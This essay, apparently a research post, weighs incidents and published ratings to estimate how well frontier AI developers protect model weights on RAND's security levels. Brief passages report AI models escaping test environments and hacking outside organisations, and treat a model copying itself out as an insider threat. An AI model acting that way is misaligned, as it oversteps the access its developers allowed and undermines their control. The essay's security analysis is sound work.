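Rating a developer at SL2 means predicting that it will stop most lone professionals but fail to stop some attackers with more people and money. Known incidents are a rough check on that prediction. The useful facts about each incident are who got in, what they reached, whether they took weights, and how capable an attacker had to be to do the same.

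News reports often mix up three kinds of incident. In a theft of weights, someone gets a copy of the file and the developer can't take it back. RAND's levels measure protection against this. In unauthorised use, someone without permission sends requests to a model that stays on a company's servers, so the company can end the access once it finds out. In the third kind, an AI agent leaves its test environment during an experiment and reaches computers that its developer meant to keep off limits, though its weights can stay where they were. In some of the best-known cases, the intruder took documents or messages, which fits none of these categories.

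### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), which relayed a New York Times story that cited two unnamed sources, the hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 (Fortune, 2024), but the public did not find out until July 2024. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government (Verdict, 2024).

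If the executives were right, this was an OC1 or OC2 attacker, and OpenAI's protection of its research discussions in 2023 was below SL2. The incident is much less informative about the security of OpenAI's weights. The hacker may have tried and failed to reach the research systems, which would be evidence of good weight security, or may never have tried. The executives' belief is hard to assess because they had decided not to publicise the breach, and a foreign government's involvement would have made that decision harder to defend. The incident fits Dean's later rating of the leading US company one level lower on secrets than on weights.

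The thief at Google was a software engineer, Linwei Ding, who already had access. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

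The difference matters because documents are much smaller than weights. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text take up about 6 megabytes, while a one-terabyte weight file is more than 160,000 times larger. A company that fails to notice documents being taken might still notice its weights being taken.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*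 (2026) reported. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) says that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing his conviction. The US State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four others on 19 October.

Ding fits the insider half of OC3, as someone with few resources and real access. The judge who acquitted him of economic espionage found no sign at trial that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing the judge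 described a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. These descriptions could both be fair, since Ding kept at it for about a year with very simple methods. Even if the Justice Department wins its appeal, he would probably still belong in OC3, because the known theft needed only an employee's login.

The Ding case is compatible with Google's claim to be aligned with SL2, because RAND's SL2 threat model excludes insiders. It counts against Dean's suggestion that Google might be at level 3, where a company has to be able to stop insiders like Ding. According to Mint, prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. An insider threat programme should detect this. But the uploads ended about 20 months before Dean's rating, and Google may have tightened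 its rules in the meantime. It may also have always guarded weights more closely than documents.

### A state group in Microsoft's email

Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a group it linked to Russian intelligence had been reading some employees' email, including that of senior leaders and security staff, since late November 2023. The group had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. Microsoft initially said it had no evidence that the group had accessed its source code or AI systems, but in March it reported that the group had used information from the emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. It reported no theft of model weights.

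Getting in required OC2 capability at most, although the intruder was a state, which would suggest OC4. A lone professional could have guessed the same password, and RAND's benchmark requires a second login factor even at SL1. The later steps may have taken more skill. Because the intruder's identity sets only an upper limit on the skill a break-in needed, a company's rating is better based on the least capable attacker with a realistic chance of doing the same thing.

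The seven weeks between the two statements are also a reason to be careful with early reassurances, because "no evidence" of access can be an honest summary of an investigation that has barely started.

### The weights that did get out

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a copy on an internet forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to be Mistral's. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

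These are the two leaks that RAND counted, and they are the closest thing on record to a theft of leading weights. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, who could then leak them just as its own staff could, so nobody had to defeat a security system. RAND's scale also covers copies at other organisations' sites, so the leaks count against Meta and Mistral. But they provide little evidence about the usual SL2 to SL3 estimates, which are mostly about companies that keep their best weights to themselves.

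The Mistral leak also supports RAND's warning that limits on outgoing data should allow for compressed copies.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered the model only to a limited number of companies for testing, and said it was powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had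 access when the story came out.

Anthropic said it was investigating. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the outside vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. Microsoft's experience shows that such statements can change, but nothing in the reports suggests that the group had a copy of the weights.

The group is hard to place on RAND's scale. A few hobbyists on a chat server look like OC1 by skill and budget. But RAND's OC1 attackers start with no access to the organisation, and this group had a contractor's credentials, which RAND would treat as an insider's advantage and so as part of OC3. The incident suggests that amateur attackers with insider access are not an especially rare or expensive combination.

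RAND's SL3 benchmark also covers suppliers, so if the contractor's environment counts, Anthropic did not fully meet the benchmark in April 2026. This counts against an SL3 rating on the checklist reading. It is weaker evidence on the outcome reading, because a login that lets someone query a model gives far less access than one that lets them copy it. The group's continued access is perhaps more worrying. Anthropic may have learned of the problem from journalists, since its statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access". A company that is slow to notice strangers using its most sensitive model might also be slow to notice someone copying it, although different teams and tools could be responsible for detecting each.

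### OpenAI's summer of 2026

Three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, broke into OpenAI employees' accounts in late July 2026 while looking for flaws to report to OpenAI's bug bounty program. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they got in through third-party software that OpenAI used for its community forum, and reached the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users. Some of those users were employees, whose accounts were linked to other services such as internal email. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had cancelled the affected logins.

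The whole job took three people less than three days. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, said it would have taken him two to three months alone without Anthropic's Claude models. The team spent at most nine person-days, so by his estimate the AI tools cut the labour by a factor of roughly five to ten. One model failed to exploit the flaw, but a better one that Anthropic released the same night succeeded the next day.

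This matters for the scale because RAND gives an OC2 attacker only several weeks, and a job that takes several months belongs to OC3. If Pedhapati is right, a job that used to take too long for an OC2 attacker now fits easily into that time. A developer that could only just stop OC2 attackers in 2024, and has not changed its defences since, could have dropped below SL2 on the outcome reading. His estimate may be too high, since people aren't very good at judging how long a task would have taken them another way. He also belongs to a team that has hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams, and the average lone professional would get less out of the same tools.

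CBS News concluded that an enemy state could probably do what Hacktron did, possibly faster. That seems right for getting into staff accounts. But an attacker with access to an employee's email still has to get past whatever protects the servers that hold the weights, so the incident doesn't show that a state could get the weights in a few days. In RAND's scoring, an operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, so Hacktron's operation probably counts as a success.

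The more famous incidents of that July involved models leaving their test environments. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Young (2026), in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*, reported that Anthropic had admitted three of its own models had hacked outside organisations. These were not thefts of weights, but they suggest that the barriers around OpenAI's research systems were weak, because OpenAI (2026) responded with a plan for stronger network and access protections and more layers of defence. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI also encrypted the model involved and cut off research access to it.

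### The pattern across the incidents

| Incident | Who got in | What they reached | Weights taken? | Least capable attacker who could plausibly have done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker, believed to be a private individual | Staff discussions | No | OC1 or OC2 |
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee | Documents on chips and software | None listed | OC3 (insider) |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | A Russian state group | Email, then some source code | None reported | OC2 for the way in; unclear after that |
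| Meta, 2023 | Someone with a copy meant for researchers | The full model | Yes | Anyone given a copy |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | A compressed older model | Yes | Anyone given a copy |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Forum members, one a contractor | Use of the model | None reported | OC1 skills with an insider's login |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Three authorised researchers | Some staff accounts | No | OC2 with AI tools |

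None of the break-ins in the table clearly needed more than OC3. But the table is a poor guide to how often state-level attacks happen or succeed, because those attacks are less likely to become public. Amateurs talk about what they have done, employees end up in court, and researchers who want a reward publish a report, while intelligence services try to leave no trace.

The incidents are more useful as evidence about the lower levels. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, people with modest resources reached messages, documents, accounts or a restricted model, and there is no public sign that they reached the weights. This is consistent with weights protected at about SL2 and other secrets protected less well, but also with SL1 weights that no capable thief had tried to steal, or SL3 weights at a company that protects its email carelessly. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence for estimates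 of SL2 to SL3, and no reason to abandon them.

### What the absence of a confirmed theft is worth

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. None of the 2026 incidents described above was a publicly confirmed theft of weights either. After the Hacktron break-in, CBS News still treated weight theft as something that could happen.

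It is tempting to take this as good news about the developers' security. A small calculation shows how little it is worth. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a developer is equally likely to be at SL2 or SL4, that over some period thieves have a 40 per cent chance of stealing its weights if it is at SL2 and a 10 per cent chance if it is at SL4, and that one theft in ten becomes public. The chance of hearing nothing is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 96 per cent at SL2 and 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 per cent at SL4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the developer is at SL2 after a period of silence:

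0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.99) ≈ 49 per cent

The silence has moved an even bet by less than one percentage point. The result depends mostly on how many thefts become public.

| Share of thefts that become public | Chance of SL2 after silence |
|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| Half | 46% |
| One in ten | 49% |
| One in a hundred | 49.9% |

The levels people actually dispute are closer together than SL2 and SL4, so silence is nearly useless for choosing between them. If the chance of theft at SL3 is 25 per cent (also invented), then in an even bet between SL2 and SL3, silence lowers the probability of SL2 only to 49.6 per cent.

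The lack of publicly reported thefts is also weak evidence that no theft has happened. If the developer is at SL2, it lowers the chance that someone has already taken the weights only from 40 per cent to 37.5 per cent (0.36 ÷ 0.96). Ladish's expectation in 2024 that states had already stolen weights is therefore about as plausible now as it was then, though he gave no evidence for it.

The absence of reported thefts at several companies is stronger evidence than at one, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If one theft in ten becomes public, the developers are all at the same security level, and thefts from them are independent, the probability of SL2 falls to 46 per cent when five developers have no reported thefts. Reaching 40 per cent takes about 13 developers, whereas one would be enough if every theft became public.

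One in ten may be too high an estimate of the share of state attacks that become public. Most of the top-level state attacks known to RAND's experts never did, and the experts could only know about attacks that somebody had noticed. A company may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Meta's and Mistral's leaks came to light because someone posted the models for anyone to download, which a state would have no reason to do. The share is probably higher for attacks by criminals, who would want to sell or use what they took. It is probably also higher for attacks on large listed companies such as Microsoft, which US rules now require to report cyberattacks within days of judging them material.

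The public also learned of the less serious incidents late. It heard about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI about 15 months after the company told its staff, and prosecutors first charged Ding almost two years after his first uploads. If thefts of weights took as long to surface, the lack of reported thefts as of late 2026 would be almost no evidence that none had happened in the past year or more, when the most valuable models appeared.

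A confirmed theft would be far stronger evidence than the absence of any reported theft. Under the same invented numbers, the chance of a public theft is 4 per cent at SL2 and 1 per cent at SL4, so one theft would raise the chance that the developer is at SL2 from 50 to 80 per cent. The strength of the evidence would also depend on who stole the weights and how much effort it took. If a lone hacker did it in a week, the developer was almost certainly below SL2, but if a major state spent two years on it, the theft would be unsurprising at SL2, SL3 or SL4.

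## Whether assessments in 2026 moved the estimate

The known incidents and the absence of reported thefts are consistent with a developer being at either SL2 or SL3, so the estimate can change only if people rate the developers again. Two ratings from 2026 disagree. In May, Theo Bearman's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached SL3. Several larger organisations also described the state of AI security that year but did not assign a level to any company.

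### The SL3 estimate of May 2026

Bearman's essay came out on 21 May 2026 in *The Attack Surface*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonpartisan think tank, publishes this newsletter through its team on frontier security. He wrote that the security of frontier AI companies was "broadly equivalent to RAND Security Level (SL) 3", meaning that it could disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. He did not explain how he reached that level, and his footnote only gives RAND's definition of SL3. He applied the rating to frontier companies as a group, whereas Thiergart had warned a year earlier that some labs were much less secure than others.

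Other parts of the essay support the figure to some extent. Bearman describes two measures from a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. One is binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs and which he classes as an SL4 measure. The other is a cap on how much data can leave the network. Anthropic enforces this cap through the network itself, while SL4 requires a limit built into hardware. He thought that OpenAI might be taking similar steps but found less public detail. So at least one developer had gone past the SL3 list in places, though that doesn't show it had everything on the list. Neither measure would stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

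The same essay also contains evidence against SL3. Bearman wrote that Anthropic's recent blunders showed "a low baseline security posture". He listed the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, a misconfigured website system that revealed the model's existence early, and the accidental release of source code for Anthropic's programming tool. A low baseline is hard to reconcile with SL3 for the whole company, but easier to reconcile with SL3 for the weights alone, because none of these lapses exposed weights. Bearman did not make that distinction.

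He argued that companies should protect their riskiest internal models against at least OC4 attackers, and that argument is just as strong if the companies are at SL2. He therefore had little reason to overstate or understate their level, or to check the figure closely. The estimate is best treated as an informed outsider's impression.

The essay does raise a problem for every company-wide rating. Developers keep unreleased models, including some without safeguards, some deliberately trained to misbehave, and some tuned for hacking. Bearman argued that the most dangerous models are probably among these, and that companies may never formally evaluate some of them. Suppose a company guards its public model at SL3 while a research team keeps a version without safeguards on a less protected cluster. A thief would prefer the internal version, which is easier to steal and more useful for causing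 harm. A rating based only on the public model would be too high.

### Assessments that gave no level

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that developers' security varies and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. That wording is compatible with any level from SL1 to SL4, because even SL4 isn't expected to stop a major state's top-priority operations. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the report. Wording that so many people have to accept tends to be cautious, so some contributors may hold much firmer views.

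In March, the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on work that companies must start years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and influencing chip designs. Systems with direct access to weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones that each occupy a single building. Any data transfer over an enclave's outgoing limit would have to go by encrypted disk, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

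Some of these requirements depart significantly from standard practice, according to the task force. Thiergart and colleagues also identified gaps in the hardware that companies can buy. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial chip makers don't promise protection against physical attack. These findings support an upper limit below SL5, which nobody disputed, but they don't help decide between estimates of SL2 and SL3.

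The task force is probably better informed about the labs' present security than anyone who has published a number. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. But it depends on the labs' cooperation, and a public rating could easily end that. Its schedule gives little sign that the labs are getting closer to SL5, the top of the scale. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted US labs to be able to adopt SL5 within three years, and the draft standard now aims for 2028 or 2029. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, the group plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier labs, and the technology will be needed in one to two years.

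The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also avoided giving a level. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he said that securing frontier AI doesn't require starting from scratch, and listed access controls, penetration tests, continuous monitoring and layered defences as foundations. Most of these appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL1 to SL3. He recommended them in general and didn't claim that any member had them all.

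Meserole's main worry about copying was adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. RAND's levels don't measure this kind of copying, because it doesn't require the weights. A developer could be at SL4 and still lose much of its lead to a competitor with many customer accounts.

In July, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* called AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly", but this was an aside in an article about models leaving their test environments, and it gave no evidence about weight storage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, also from July, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any developer, but that grade combines six areas of safety, so it can't be converted into a security level.

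At the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for the information that all these accounts lack. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported for Reuters that Khanna wanted data on every known attempt by hostile actors to get at the companies' weights, and details of the companies' defences. Full answers would be better evidence than anything outsiders have used so far, but they would cover only the attempts that the companies noticed and would rely on the companies' descriptions of their own defences.

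### RAND's plan for reaching SL3

On 25 August, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which breaks the level down into 262 specific controls. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls protect weights against organised crime and insiders, and address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND wants organisations to be able to introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

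RAND's abstract does not place any developer on the scale, so the plan offers only indirect evidence about current security. RAND probably would not have seen a need for the plan if every organisation with valuable weights were already at SL3. But the intended readers may include smaller developers and cloud companies, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

If Thiergart was right in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and if six to 12 months is a realistic schedule, those labs had enough time to finish by the summer of 2026, which makes Bearman's estimate plausible. However, the schedule only shows how long the work should take once a company commits to it. RAND's 2024 report estimated about a year for most of its urgent priorities, and its lead author said in early 2025 that companies had still not dealt with many of the weaknesses.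 Dean forecast that the leading US developer would be at level 3 by December 2026, but a company that began on the day RAND published the new plan would finish between late February and late August 2027.

The number 31 is close to what RAND's 2024 scoring would produce. RAND listed 38 routes that year and described eight as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3, leaving 30 that an SL3 system has to address. RAND may have revised the list since, but the similar count suggests that SL3 still covers roughly the same routes.

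The number of safeguards has changed much more. RAND's overview tables in 2024 had 106 measures for SL1 to SL3 combined, and the new plan has 262 controls. This doesn't necessarily make SL3 stricter, because one item from 2024, such as an insider threat programme, can become several controls. But the longer list does make the same company look worse to an assessor who requires every item. If a company has a 99 per cent chance of having each control in place, independently of the others, its chance of having all 106 is about 34 per cent (0.99^106), and its chance of having all 262 is about 7 per cent.

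A rater who asks only whether a company has most of the controls would see no such change. Comparing a rating based on the 2024 list with one based on the 2026 list therefore requires knowing which list and scoring rule each rater used. The May and August ratings give little detail on either. Bearman can't have used the 262 controls, since RAND published them three months after his essay.

In the long run the new format should make ratings easier to compare. Two inspectors can check the same numbered controls and see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with broad requirements such as reducing the number of people with access. Thiergart and colleagues also based the SL5 draft on Special Publication 800-53, partly so that organisations already using that catalogue could adopt the draft more easily. A company that documents its controls for US government customers could reuse some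 of that evidence to show how close it is to SL3.

### How a level can fall while the defences stay the same

On the outcome reading, a level compares a company's defences with what attackers can do. Let *W* be the amount of skilled work an attacker needs to reach the weights, and let *c(k)* be the work that one operation of class OC*k* can do. Ignoring everything except labour, the company's level is the highest *k* for which

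*c(k)* < *W*

If AI tools let every attacker work *m* times as fast, the condition becomes *m* × *c(k)* < *W*. The company's level can then drop even though its defences, and so *W*, haven't changed.

RAND's definitions give rough values for *c(k)*. If "several days" means five working days, "several weeks" four weeks and "several months" four months, an OC1 attacker has about 5 person-days of work, an OC2 attacker 20, an OC3 team of ten 800, and an OC4 operation of 100 people 24,000. The table applies these values to three invented companies, with speed-ups of five and ten, which are roughly what the Hacktron researchers' estimate of their own gain implies.

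| Skilled work needed to reach the weights | Level in 2024 | Level if attackers work 5 times as fast | Level if attackers work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | SL2 | SL1 | SL1 |
| 1,000 days | SL3 | SL2 | SL2 |
| 10,000 days | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |

The second and third companies had the same level in 2024, but only the one with a small margin loses it. An OC2 attacker needs a 40-fold speed-up to match the labour of an OC3 team, so a five- to tenfold speed-up moves the attacker up about half a level (log 5 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.44, and log 10 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.62). That is about the difference between the 2024 estimate of "between SL2 and SL3" and the 2026 estimate of "broadly SL3". A developer might therefore have improved by half a level on the checklist without its weights becoming any harder to steal.

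The model doesn't account for the fact that AI tools speed up finding and exploiting software flaws much more than they speed up bribing an employee or waiting for someone to open an infected file. It also leaves out the limit that the attacker's budget puts on spending on the tools, especially at OC2, where the whole operation has $10,000. The speed-up it uses comes from one skilled team's estimate of one job.

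Other evidence does show attackers' tools improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a complex cyber range, a test network for practising attacks, and Meserole reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved it. AISI's evaluation, published on 30 April 2026, found that GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate per token across a range of autonomous tasks. Bearman cited a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. At those rates, capabilities grow at least eightfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. These are results on test tasks, and a frontier developer has staff who look for intruders and respond to them, so the rates shouldn't be used as values of *m* in the table above.

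Attackers who can't use the best commercial models don't have to wait long for similar open models, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

Criminals have started to use AI in cyberattacks. Google reported in May 2026 that a criminal group was preparing to attack many targets with a zero-day exploit. Google had high confidence that the group had developed the exploit with AI's help. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions the case. Meserole told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals were making money from AI-generated ransomware. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, had warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that AI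 models would increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources.

A larger supply of zero-days would also threaten the two independent layers that RAND requires at SL3. According to Meserole, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used models that are now well out of date to find 15 zero-days in open-source software in spring 2025. If a criminal group can do the same, two layers may no longer be enough against OC3. But a flaw helps an attacker only if it is in software that guards the weights and remains unfixed until the attack.

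Faster attacks also mean that RAND's SL2 deadline of 21 days for installing security updates on production systems offers less protection. Bearman wrote that the average gap between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. In 2022, a company that took all 21 days would usually have finished long before an exploit appeared, but now it could be exposed for nearly three weeks while meeting the deadline. The figure covers flaws in general, and many of them wouldn't help anyone reach a model's weights, so the loss of protection is smaller than these averages suggest.

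Defenders benefit from the same tools, which raises *W*. Meserole pointed to programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give vetted security specialists early access to models that are good at finding flaws. Frontier developers have an unusual advantage because they can use their own models before anyone else. The advantage is smaller for software they buy, since a developer that finds a flaw may have to wait for the supplier to fix it. Whether levels have fallen overall depends on whether attackers or defenders have gained more, and the published estimates don't address this.

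RAND's classes can also be read in a way that avoids the drop. If OC2 means an attacker as capable as a lone professional was in 2024, a lone professional with good AI tools may now count as OC3. The company would then stay at SL2, but there would be far more OC3 attackers. RAND described each class by both its resources and the capability of its operations, which supports either reading. Theft becomes more likely under both, so an unchanged level in 2026 should be less reassuring than the same level was in 2024.

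AI also adds a kind of attacker that the 2024 estimates didn't consider. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specific to it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did not give OpenAI and Anthropic the SL3 label because neither was secure against current AI agents. A company could get a lower rating in 2026 than in 2024 because raters now judge it against more threats.

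### The estimates in order of date

The table includes only sources that gave a level, or a description that translates into one.

| Published | Who | Level | Companies | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (talk) | Ladish | Between SL2 and SL3 | Most developers | "Informed guess" |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Barely stops amateurs (roughly SL1) | Leading US labs | None given |
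| September 2024 (date on paper) | Belfield | Below SL3 | All companies | None given; stated as fact |
| April 2025, for December 2024 | Dean | Level 2; Google perhaps level 3 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Firm on the start-ups, "might" for Google |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Finishing SL2, moving to SL3; a few starting on SL4, some much lower | Most frontier labs | Firm on most labs, "maybe" for SL4 |
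| August 2025 | AI Lab Watch | OpenAI slightly above SL2; Google DeepMind's claim of SL2 credible | Two companies | A guess for OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Bearman | About SL3 | Frontier companies | "Broadly" |
| August 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead | Below SL3, possibly better for weights alone | OpenAI, Anthropic | Unsure how AI agents fit the scale |

The two highest figures are Thiergart's and Bearman's, and a lower one followed each about three months later. Companies' security is unlikely to have improved and then got worse twice in that time, so much of the variation probably comes from the raters.

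### What explains the higher figures

Real improvement probably accounts for part of the difference between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic has published specific measures, allowlisting and a data cap, and would be embarrassed if the details turned out to be false. It would also be surprising if Anthropic protected its weights no better than in 2022, when Ladish was half of its security team. The evidence that other developers have improved is weaker, and Bearman's suggestion about OpenAI is tentative.

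Looser scoring could explain just as much. Two authors who agree about every safeguard might still describe the invented developer with the nearest-fit score of 2.55 differently, one as "between SL2 and SL3" and the other as "broadly equivalent to SL3". Ladish and Bearman may differ only in how strictly they score.

Developers' own claims have probably raised some estimates. The only company measures that Bearman cites as evidence of higher security come from Anthropic's own documents, and Thiergart's knowledge of the labs came mostly from dealing with them. Anthropic's 2025 claim sounds like SL3 to anyone who misses that it excludes insiders with access. Outsiders have few other sources, so they would repeat an exaggeration as easily as an accurate claim. Reliance on company statements can't fully explain the higher estimates, though, because AI Lab Watch also worked from such statements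 and arrived at a figure near SL2.

The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from the AI Futures Project, because only in this comparison do the raters belong to the same organisation. Its AI 2027 forecast put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 and the leading US company at level 3 by December 2026. Steady progress between Dean's figures for December 2025 and December 2026 would have brought that company to level 3 by about the middle of 2026. The project's less favourable judgement in August therefore suggests slower progress than it had expected. But the project had added AI agents to the test, and it left open whether the companies had moved from level 2 to level 3 on Dean's original question, which was about weights alone.
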